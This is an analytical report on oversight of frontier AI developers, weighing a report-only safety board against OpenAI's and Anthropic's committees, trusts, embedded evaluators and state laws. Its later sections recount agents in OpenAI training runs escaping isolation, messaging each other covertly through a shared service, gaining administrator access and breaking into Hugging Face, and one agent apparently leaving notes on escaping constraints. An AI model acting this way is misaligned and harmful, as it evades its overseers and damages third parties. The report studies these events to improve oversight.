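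When deciding safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not weigh shareholders' profits. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, largely because of this duty and the power to halt a release. Their doubts in 2026 were about whether anyone was using these powers well enough.

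The memorandum also requires a yearly report on the company's progress towards its mission, from which the public had hoped to learn more. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. None had appeared by early September 2026, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December. The memorandum does not require the report to discuss the SSC, so even a report published on time might have left out the committee's work.

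The attorneys general can sue as well as ask for reports. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. No court has ruled on the claims, but the suit suggests that an overseer with control over a company may have to answer for how it used that control. This is one reason some people would prefer to serve on a board that has no control.

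### Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic's directors, like those of other companies, can order its managers to delay or cancel a release, but they are chosen in an unusual way. In 2023 Anthropic described a new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees could choose some of the directors at first and a majority later. The company also had to notify them before certain actions that could significantly change its business. Sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent.

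The trust has no vote on individual models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a manager called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. If they approved it, they first had to share their decision, the report on the model's capabilities and any feedback they had received with the board and the trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy and now publishes periodic risk reports.

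Under those rules, the trustees could read the file for any one release and comment on it, but they could not intervene as the directors could. On paper, the trust was therefore a report-only body for releases. But managers who send reports to the trustees know that the trustees choose directors, who can replace the chief executive. A company might therefore keep the trust fully informed while neglecting a board like Farrow's.

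### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic added another kind of overseer called an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first such arrangement, with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

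Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and may publish without permission. The third tier, which so far contains only METR, has similar publication rights and much wider access.

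METR cannot halt a training run or a release. In return, it can tell the public what it found about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up any veto over these reports but can still redact narrowly defined kinds of information. METR may publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

A reader can then at least learn that something is missing and that METR objects, but still can't judge the dispute. The information a company most wants to keep from competitors may also show how dangerous a model is. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap had caused disputes. Earlier in the negotiations, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

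Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has similar daily access, since Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. But METR lacks the authority of bank examiners, who work for a government that can demand records by law and penalise a bank that ignores their findings. Anthropic chose METR, and no regulator has to act on what METR reports.

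### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would receive "employee-like access" to his company too. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
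- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- Transluce is spending six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training.

Unlike the others, Goodfire helps OpenAI debug and improve its models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. This is closer to technical consulting than to oversight. One organisation could do both, but it would then be assessing models it had helped to fix.

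The terms for Apollo are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, and that the group may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes further terms at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
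|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can open | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; no internal Slack messages |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance; Apollo may ask to speak to others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security risk or intellectual property |
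| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may publicly dispute | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs it has access to show the gap. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

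A rule like this has a legitimate purpose, because employees can be mistaken and an unconfirmed remark could mislead the public. But it makes the company the judge of facts that only its own staff know. A safety board could use a milder version that gives the company a fixed period to correct a statement, after which the board may report it as disputed.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who thought only two of the four assessors could talk to employees at all. If an employee who lacks prior approval approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

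OpenAI also has some control over who the assessors are. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the team. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors have made similar complaints about access. Apollo has called the limits on its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its access was not like an employee's.

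METR can examine risks and practices across much of Anthropic, but at OpenAI it starts with a single training run. Because METR works at both companies, its skill or reputation cannot explain the difference. The companies set the terms of access themselves, and either could narrow them in the next agreement. As thezvi notes, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. A report-only board would need to check this routinely, because a well-designed test is of little use if managers may skip it.

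### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers rely mainly on their own managers. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework named internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that would approve the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold. These councils have decision power, but they are part of the company whose models they review.

Meta's framework from the same month left decisions about serious risks to senior leaders. Meta's Oversight Board has no say over which AI models the company releases. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, proposed making individual employees responsible for particular risks. This may help identify who failed, but it doesn't provide an independent reader of safety reports.

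Google, Meta and xAI may soon have more outside scrutiny. According to UA.News, they signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI has presented its four assessments as partly fulfilling its commitments under that agreement. If they do, the agreement does not require companies to give evaluators anything like METR's access at Anthropic.

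### Few boards beyond the board of directors

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored the written safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A developer that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent.

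In the governance assessment, only three of the developers had board-level risk committees, and almost none had an oversight body outside the board of directors. A safety board that can see reports but has no decision power has hardly been tried in the industry. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a developer with good practices but a vague document would score badly. The scores also predate the embedded evaluators, who have since given two of the largest developers some outside oversight without creating a permanent board.

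### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The law lets each company choose the form of its internal oversight, so a company may have no safety board, or have one without decision power.

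It does give directors one right to information. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and it must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. At Larkfield, a tester's anonymous complaint about the outdated version of Wren would reach the directors within three months. Farrow would receive the complaint only if the charter required it, and a quarterly report could arrive long after the release.

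The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about who should do what. Developers may follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The safety chapter asks developers to divide four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company assesses and reduces serious risks
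- managing those risks
- supporting and monitoring that work
- giving assurance that it is adequate.

A developer may assign the oversight role to a committee of its board of directors or to another suitable independent body, such as a council. The Code does not require this body to have veto power over releases, so a report-only board could probably fill the role. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources would help Farrow more than a more impressive title, because a board of five part-time members cannot check an AI developer's tests without help.

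OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, to comply with both regimes. It covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models that it uses internally. Not For Private Gain points out that breaking this framework can bring penalties under the California law, but considers it weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*, partly because it does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities. A developer can thus give an internal reviewer strong responsibilities in one document and omit them from the document that the state enforces.

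### Which positions are report-only?

| Body or person | Strongest right over a particular release | Report-only? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Veto, and power to require safety measures | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | No, because its members are company leaders who may also make operational decisions |
| Kolter and Christiano as observers on the company's board | Be informed | Only in that role, since both also sit on the SSC |
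| Anthropic's board of directors | Direct | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Be informed and comment, under the 2025 policy | Formally, but it also chooses directors |
| METR at Anthropic | Be informed, and publish findings | Yes |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Be informed about one subject | Yes, but it needs permission to publish |
| Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Be informed within an agreed scope | Yes, for the assignment |
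| Goodfire at OpenAI | Help to improve the model | No |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve the response to a warning | No |

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to Larkfield's safety board. It sees a wide range of internal evidence, takes no part in operational decisions, and does not need the company's approval for its reports. But neither Anthropic's directors nor any regulator must respond to those reports, and no known rule stops METR from telling managers what it thinks they should do. Larkfield's board has a no-influence rule and a right to address the directors, but it lacks METR's freedom to publish.

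OpenAI's SSC and Anthropic's trust both have powers that METR lacks, so neither is a good guide to how a report-only board would fare. OpenAI's staff answer the SSC's questions knowing that it can delay their model, and Anthropic's managers give information to trustees who help choose the company's directors. An outside evaluator like METR can only embarrass the company, and it may be reluctant to do even that while it hopes for wider access the following year.

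## What incentives would a report-only safety board face inside an AI developer?

An overseer may go easy on a company to gain future favours, and managers may tell less to an overseer they expect to cause them trouble. Economists have modelled both problems in ordinary companies, and their models apply to a safety board if each term in the models matches something in the board's design.

### When a chief executive shares information

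Most boards of directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) explains how these two jobs can conflict. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes the board more likely to overrule them, and chief executives like to be in control.

In the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005) describe a company choosing a project. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth investigating and decides whether to tell the board. The directors have time to study only one group, so without this information their research is useless. The directors then try to take over the decision, and are more likely to succeed if they are independent and well informed. If they fail, they can only advise.

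The chief executive shares the information when

A + p × (m − b) ≥ 0

- A is what better advice is worth to the chief executive.
- p is how much sharing raises the chance that the board takes over.
- m is the value of the mistakes that an informed board would avoid if it took over.
- b is what staying in control is worth to the chief executive.

Suppose that for Joan Petrie, Larkfield's chief executive, A is 6, m is 1 and b is 51. She shares information with the board if 6 is at least 50 × p, where p is how much sharing raises her chance of being overruled, so she accepts an increase of up to 12 percentage points. Because p rises with the board's independence, a chief executive tells the board everything until its independence passes a threshold, and nothing beyond that. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that monitors less.

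If the board cannot take over, p is zero and Petrie always gains from sharing. Adams and Ferreira find the same result for companies with two boards, one that only advises and one that only monitors. The chief executive always informs the advisory board, as long as it passes nothing on to the monitoring board. If the two boards shared everything, they would in effect be a single board.

### What escalation does to candour

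A safety board that never passes on what it learns would be useless in an emergency, so it has to accept that people will be somewhat less candid with it. Suppose Larkfield's directors overrule Petrie in a fifth of the cases that Denise Farrow's safety board brings to them, and never hear about the cases it keeps to itself. Petrie's gain from sharing information with the board then depends on how often it escalates and whether it gives her advice in return.

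| How often the board escalates | Rise in Petrie's chance of being overruled | Her gain from sharing if the board advises her | Her gain if it may not advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 points | 6 | 0 |
| Half the time | 10 points | 1 | −5 |
| Always | 20 points | −4 | −10 |

If the board can give advice, Petrie keeps sharing until it escalates more than 60 percent of what it learns. Without advice, she gains nothing from sharing, and any chance of escalation leaves her worse off. A strict no-influence rule, which stops the board from advising on a release, therefore removes her main reason to volunteer anything, so a board under such a rule has to depend on compulsory access.

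Compulsory access has limits too. Adams and Ferreira assumed that a board usually could not punish a chief executive for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what they should have been told. Larkfield's board is better placed because it receives every test report, whether or not Petrie wants to send it. But it will not automatically receive a tester's private doubts or a plan that nobody has written down.

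Larkfield could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which findings go to the directors, such as any failed test. Staff could then discuss smaller worries with Farrow without expecting the directors to hear about them. But staff would also have a reason to keep a bad result just short of a failure.

An adviser's own preferences also limit how useful its advice is. In the model, the best project is a point between 0 and 1, and the chief executive's favourite lies a fixed distance from the board's. The board is tempted to exaggerate to move the decision towards its favourite, and the chief executive knows this. If their favourites are 0.01 apart, the board can credibly say which of seven ranges contains the best project, but it can distinguish only three ranges if they are 0.05 apart. A safety board known to want more testing for every model would have the same problem, because Petrie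 could not tell a serious warning from a routine one.

### What directors and company data show

The most direct test of the model comes from Sweden, where Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, surveyed all the resident directors and chief executives of listed companies. The survey was answered by 502 directors, about 37 percent of those asked, and by 126 chief executives and their deputies.

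Directors whose chief executive often asked for their advice felt better informed. Directors who spent more time evaluating managers than contributing to strategy participated less in discussions and thought that the chief executive valued their contributions less. Chief executives likewise reported valuing directors' contributions more if they often asked for advice, and less if they thought their board mainly evaluated managers.

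One result complicates the case for a board without power. Directors who believed their board usually made the final strategic decisions reported more advising and less monitoring. Adams suggests that a board in control may monitor less so that the chief executive keeps sharing information. Managers may therefore be wary mainly of being evaluated, whether or not the evaluator can overrule them. Farrow's board does little except evaluate, so its members might be told less than directors who can vote.

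The survey recorded what people believed about their boards, and it can't show that asking for advice caused anyone to share more information. A chief executive may consult and inform the same people because he or she trusts them. Directors who called themselves friends of the chief executive were also more likely to say that they gave advice.

Studies of company data support the trade-off, though the data don't include what anyone told the board. Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, used social ties to identify friendly boards. When a company announced a takeover, its shares did better with a friendly board if advice was likely to be valuable, but worse if the chief executive needed close monitoring. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, found that boards whose independent directors did a lot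 of monitoring gave chief executives less excess pay and were more likely to replace them after poor results. Those boards also gave weaker strategic advice, and their managers became more short-sighted.

A more recent model, from Gregor and Michaeli (2024), gives a reason to want a board that disagrees with the chief executive. In the model, the chief executive chooses what kind of information to collect about a project before asking the directors to approve it. This can happen with new technology that the directors know little about, and a cautious board can then improve investment decisions. AI developers are in a similar position, since they design many of their own safety tests. But the directors in the model can refuse the project. Petrie doesn't need Farrow's approval, so she has much less reason to respond to Farrow's caution by designing a better test.

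### When an overseer gains from silence

Jean Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied an overseer who may hide what they find. His model has an owner, a worker and an overseer who sometimes discovers how easy the worker's job is. The overseer can show the owner the evidence or pretend to have found nothing, but cannot forge evidence. A worker with an easy job gains if the owner believes it is hard, because the worker can then do less for the same pay. The worker can offer the overseer part of that gain to hide the evidence.

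Honest reporting pays when

R > k × G

Here R is how much the overseer gains by reporting, G is the worker's gain from concealment, and k is the share of G that the worker can pass to the overseer. In Tirole's model, the owner prevents collusion by making the reward for reporting too large for the worker to match.

At Larkfield, the managers correspond to the worker and a safety board member to the overseer. Suppose the managers will earn $3 million in bonuses if Wren comes out on time, and can pass 7 percent of that, or $210,000, to a member who keeps quiet. This doesn't require a bribe, because a member who notices that critics tend not to be reappointed already has a reason to keep quiet. If the member owns shares, silence also protects their value, even if the managers offer nothing.

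| What the member could lose by reporting | Assumption | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reappointment | The chance of another three-year term, worth $300,000 in fees, falls from 90% to 40% | $150,000 |
| Later work for the company | The chance of a $400,000 consulting contract falls from 20% to 5% | $60,000 |
| Share value | Shares worth $1 million fall by 5% | $50,000 |
| Total | | $260,000 |

On the other side, suppose a member who reports gains respect from colleagues worth $40,000. A member who stays silent has a 25 percent chance of being found out, which would cost $600,000 in lost reputation and work, or $150,000 on average. Reporting avoids that loss, so it is worth $190,000 in total, compared with $260,000 for silence.

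If Larkfield bars members from owning shares, the value of silence falls to $210,000, which is still too high to make reporting the better choice for them. If it also bars them from working for the company later, the value falls to $150,000 and reporting becomes the better choice. A single non-renewable term would be enough on its own, because it would cut the original total to $110,000.

If the term is renewable, doubling the fee would double the expected loss from not being reappointed, to $300,000. A company that pays its overseers generously and decides every three years whether to keep them may therefore unintentionally discourage them from speaking up.

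These figures are invented, and some people would report a dangerous model regardless of the consequences for themselves. The calculation matters for everyone else, and a company can't reliably tell which kind of person it is appointing.

Managers can also reward an overseer for not looking in the first place. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and shows that the owner can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort. A member of Farrow's board who never opens the appendices has nothing to conceal, and nobody could easily prove that the neglect was deliberate. Members would be less tempted to skip the appendices if the board's own staff summarised every one.

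### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India changed several of these incentives at once. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often charged less than the readings would have cost to take, which suggests that some never took them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test an alternative, described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

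The researchers studied 473 plants for two years and put 233 of them under new rules. They assigned auditors to these 233 plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' visits. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new rules, they reported much more accurately, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the result does not show how much each one contributed. The rechecks may matter most for a safety board, since they raise the chance that someone will catch a false report.

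Duflo and colleagues also arranged for government inspectors to visit a randomly chosen half of the plants about four times a year instead of twice. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because any punishment was still several steps away. More frequent reports from Farrow's board could similarly produce a longer list of problems without changing how Larkfield trains its models.

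Several proposals for regulating AI would repeat Gujarat's original arrangement. Under these proposals, government-licensed private organisations would check developers' safety work. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these organisations. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have its own reason to look carefully.

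### Why the temptation differs from sanctions

Under General License H, an American parent company had an incentive to interfere in its subsidiary's Iranian deals, because a bad deal cost it money. The US government punished interference, and larger deals could bring larger fines, since the usual maximum civil penalty under US law is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the transaction's value.

Farrow's position is nearly the reverse. Her board loses no money if Wren fails a test, and its members may gain by keeping quiet. If Petrie withholds a report, no outside agency has the job of demanding it for the board. Petrie also gains by releasing Wren sooner. If Wren will earn $5 million a day, a 30-day delay costs $150 million.

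The contrast is only partial, in part because some states have passed laws penalizing AI developers for breaking their own safety promises. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million under Senate Bill 53 each time a large developer violates its published framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

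Neither law gives a safety board the right to receive reports. But Larkfield could include that right in its published framework, and California could then penalise the company for withholding reports. This would give Farrow an outside enforcer without giving her any power over releases. Larkfield could later remove the right, though it would have to publish and explain the change.

The fines are small compared with the gains from speed. At $5 million a day, Wren would earn enough to cover the maximum California fine in less than five hours. Unlike a sanctions penalty, the fine doesn't grow with the value of the product. However, a violation could also damage the company's reputation or lead to a more expensive lawsuit.

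Developers also have their own reasons to find failures early. A model that attacks another company can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. OpenAI slowed its training and promised new safeguards after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

The weeks before the attack show how weak this interest can be while the harm is still uncertain. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyberattack evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. A company may care a lot about avoiding a disaster while the people running a particular test care more about finishing it. A safety board would be most useful before the harm is obvious to everyone.

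Some members would be tempted to interfere. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years, and listed slowing development as one of the steps developers can take. His seat on the SSC gives him a lawful way to act on that view. A member of Farrow's board with the same beliefs would find it very hard to read a worrying report and say nothing to the staff. People who care enough about safety to report honestly may also be the most likely to break a no-influence rule.

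### What a written warning does to directors

Delaware law gives a report-only board some indirect force. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, about a healthcare company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors, a Delaware judge wrote that a company's directors must try in good faith to ensure that compliance information reaches them. The state's supreme court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors can breach it by setting up no reporting system or by consciously ignoring the one they have. Shareholders often accuse directors of ignoring "red flags", or clear signs that the company is breaking the law.

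Such claims rarely succeed, because shareholders must show bad faith and not just poor judgement. If they do, the company's charter can't excuse the directors from paying damages, though it can for ordinary carelessness.

Since 2019, Delaware courts have let several of these suits proceed over products central to the company. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had repeatedly found listeria in its plants before an outbreak killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The directors of Clovis, a drug company, had received reports suggesting that managers were exaggerating the results of a cancer drug trial. Boeing's directors faced a claim that they had treated the first 737 Max crash as a public relations problem. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In each case the court decided only that the claim could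 proceed.

Suppose Farrow, who has no vote, sends Larkfield's directors a memo saying that Wren's cyberattack results come from an older version of the model. Before the memo, a director who had seen only the one-line summary could honestly claim not to know this. Afterwards, doing nothing is more dangerous for the directors, because one who doesn't respond may have consciously ignored a warning.

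The danger Farrow's memo poses to Larkfield's directors depends on whether releasing Wren would be illegal. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because the duty to watch for lawbreaking does not make directors liable for misjudging business risk. If Larkfield's published framework promises to test the final version of every model, releasing Wren would probably violate California's law, and the memo would be a red flag. Without such a promise, the directors are largely free to take the risk the memo describes. Each specific promise a company makes in public therefore gives a report-only board more influence.

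The same law can discourage people from writing things down. Shareholders with a proper purpose may inspect certain company records. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, these have mainly been formal documents such as minutes and papers given to the board. A lawyer might therefore advise Farrow to phone the directors, or to send her concerns through the legal department in the hope of keeping them confidential. Managers might rewrite "failed" as "needs further work" before the directors see it.

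But a lack of records can also hurt directors. In the Blue Bell case, the missing minutes supported the claim that the board had made no effort to oversee food safety. The best protection for a director is a written warning together with a written answer that shows what the board considered and why it acted as it did. The board can give such an answer without delaying a release. Larkfield's directors could ask a law firm to review the tests, record its advice and still release Wren on the original date.

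Written warnings also affect what Petrie tells Farrow. If a memo makes the directors more likely to intervene, it raises p in the Adams and Ferreira model and gives Petrie more reason to keep the next problem from the safety board. The safety board then has a greater need for sources of information that Petrie doesn't control.

### The outside interests of OpenAI's directors

In July 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are prominent OpenAI customers, profiled on its website. It also argues that most directors on the two boards have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI industry that could affect their judgement.

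A customer's interest is harder to classify than a shareholder's. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may want the next one quickly and on favorable terms, and its chief executive may not want to fall out with a supplier. But the bank would also suffer if the model leaked its data or attacked its systems. Vélez and Vince could therefore have a business reason to press for speed, safety or both.

Directors who serve only on the Foundation's board still face part of the problem. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. A safety warning that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would cost the Foundation about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it had planned to spend over a year. Directors could feel that pressure even if they owned no shares, because a less valuable stake means less money for medical research and other causes they care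 about.

OpenAI has taken some steps to address these concerns. After an outside law firm reviewed the board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman, the company said in March 2024 that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. Its agreements with the attorneys general require a majority of its directors to be independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI meets that requirement if "independent" only means not employed by the company.

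These safeguards depend heavily on the directors' judgement. The board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director, and OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict policy. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training in their duties to each, but the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it. The directors' duty to disregard profits in safety decisions is also hard to enforce, because a director who wants an early release can honestly believe the release is safe enough.

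No public evidence shows that a director's outside interest has changed a safety decision at OpenAI, but the public record is too thin to rule it out. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether, before the attack on Hugging Face, anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes from test environments. If nobody did, better rules on directors' interests would not have helped, because the committee would have had nothing to decide.

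## What would the board need to know, and how could reports mislead it?

A safety board at an AI developer mostly reads judgements, which are harder to verify than reports of events. If someone at Larkfield concludes that Wren is unlikely to help a criminal break into a hospital's network, no document can prove it. When Dana Whitlock read that Corliss Pumps' Dubai subsidiary had lost $400,000 on a contract in Shiraz, an auditor who doubted the loss could have checked the invoices.

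Such a judgement depends heavily on the test behind it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computer systems while working on hard hacking problems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Two honest testers could therefore give Denise Farrow's board figures a hundred times apart for the same model.

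A judgement can also go out of date within days. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in early July after repairing the system that the agents had exploited, and by 8 July the agents had found a way around the repairs. Even experts with good access may be unsure what they are seeing. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, changed its understanding of what might slow Anthropic's research several times in eleven weeks while studying how fast that research was speeding up.

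Reporting to a board can fail in four ways. Staff may not recognise a sign of danger, managers may not pass it on, the report may be incomplete or too favourable, or the board may not be free to repeat what it has learned.

### Staff see a sign but do not recognise it

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. It meant to keep many of the AI agents in these training runs apart from one another and off the internet, but the agents got around both limits. They left notes for one another in a shared internal service, using it as a message board.

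| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note | Nothing known |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | A team saw message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | Responders traced an alert to the message board; on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
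| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Hacking tests had resumed |
| 10–13 July | Found passwords for Hugging Face and broke into its servers | Nobody connected OpenAI's agents to the attack |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
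| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents; it told Hugging Face and the public |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the 17 July enquiry.

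Several people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Their staff also removed the most visible sign of the problem when they rebuilt the service. There may have been other clues: Reuters reported that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, though Reuters could not establish a link to the attack.

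How a company classifies an incident affects who hears about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks by unacceptable means. If Farrow's board had a right only to reports of "safety incidents", Larkfield's staff could record a crashed server as an IT fault and have no reason to send her the report.

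It is unclear when OpenAI's SSC first heard about any of this. In its July disclosure, OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls, so the members knew about the attack by then. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI also promised committee oversight of the investigation. In its August post, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test, but it did not mention the committee.

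Direct incident alerts would have helped most here. Someone who read the May observation, the June alert and the July outage in one list would have been more likely to connect them than three groups that each dealt with one. Even so, Farrow's part-time members would have had to notice what OpenAI's engineers missed, and their main advantage would have been that they had no test to finish.

A board also needs to know which systems are unmonitored, since they cannot trigger alerts. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier,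 an automated filter for dangerous material. A list of unmonitored systems might have exposed OpenAI's gap in advance, but not Anthropic's, because nobody there knew about it.

For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A board that received the same alerts could check whether responders followed that rule.

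### Managers do not tell the board

OpenAI's former directors had all the powers that Farrow's board lacks, but some of them say they still learned important news by accident. Helen Toner, who left the board in November 2023, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

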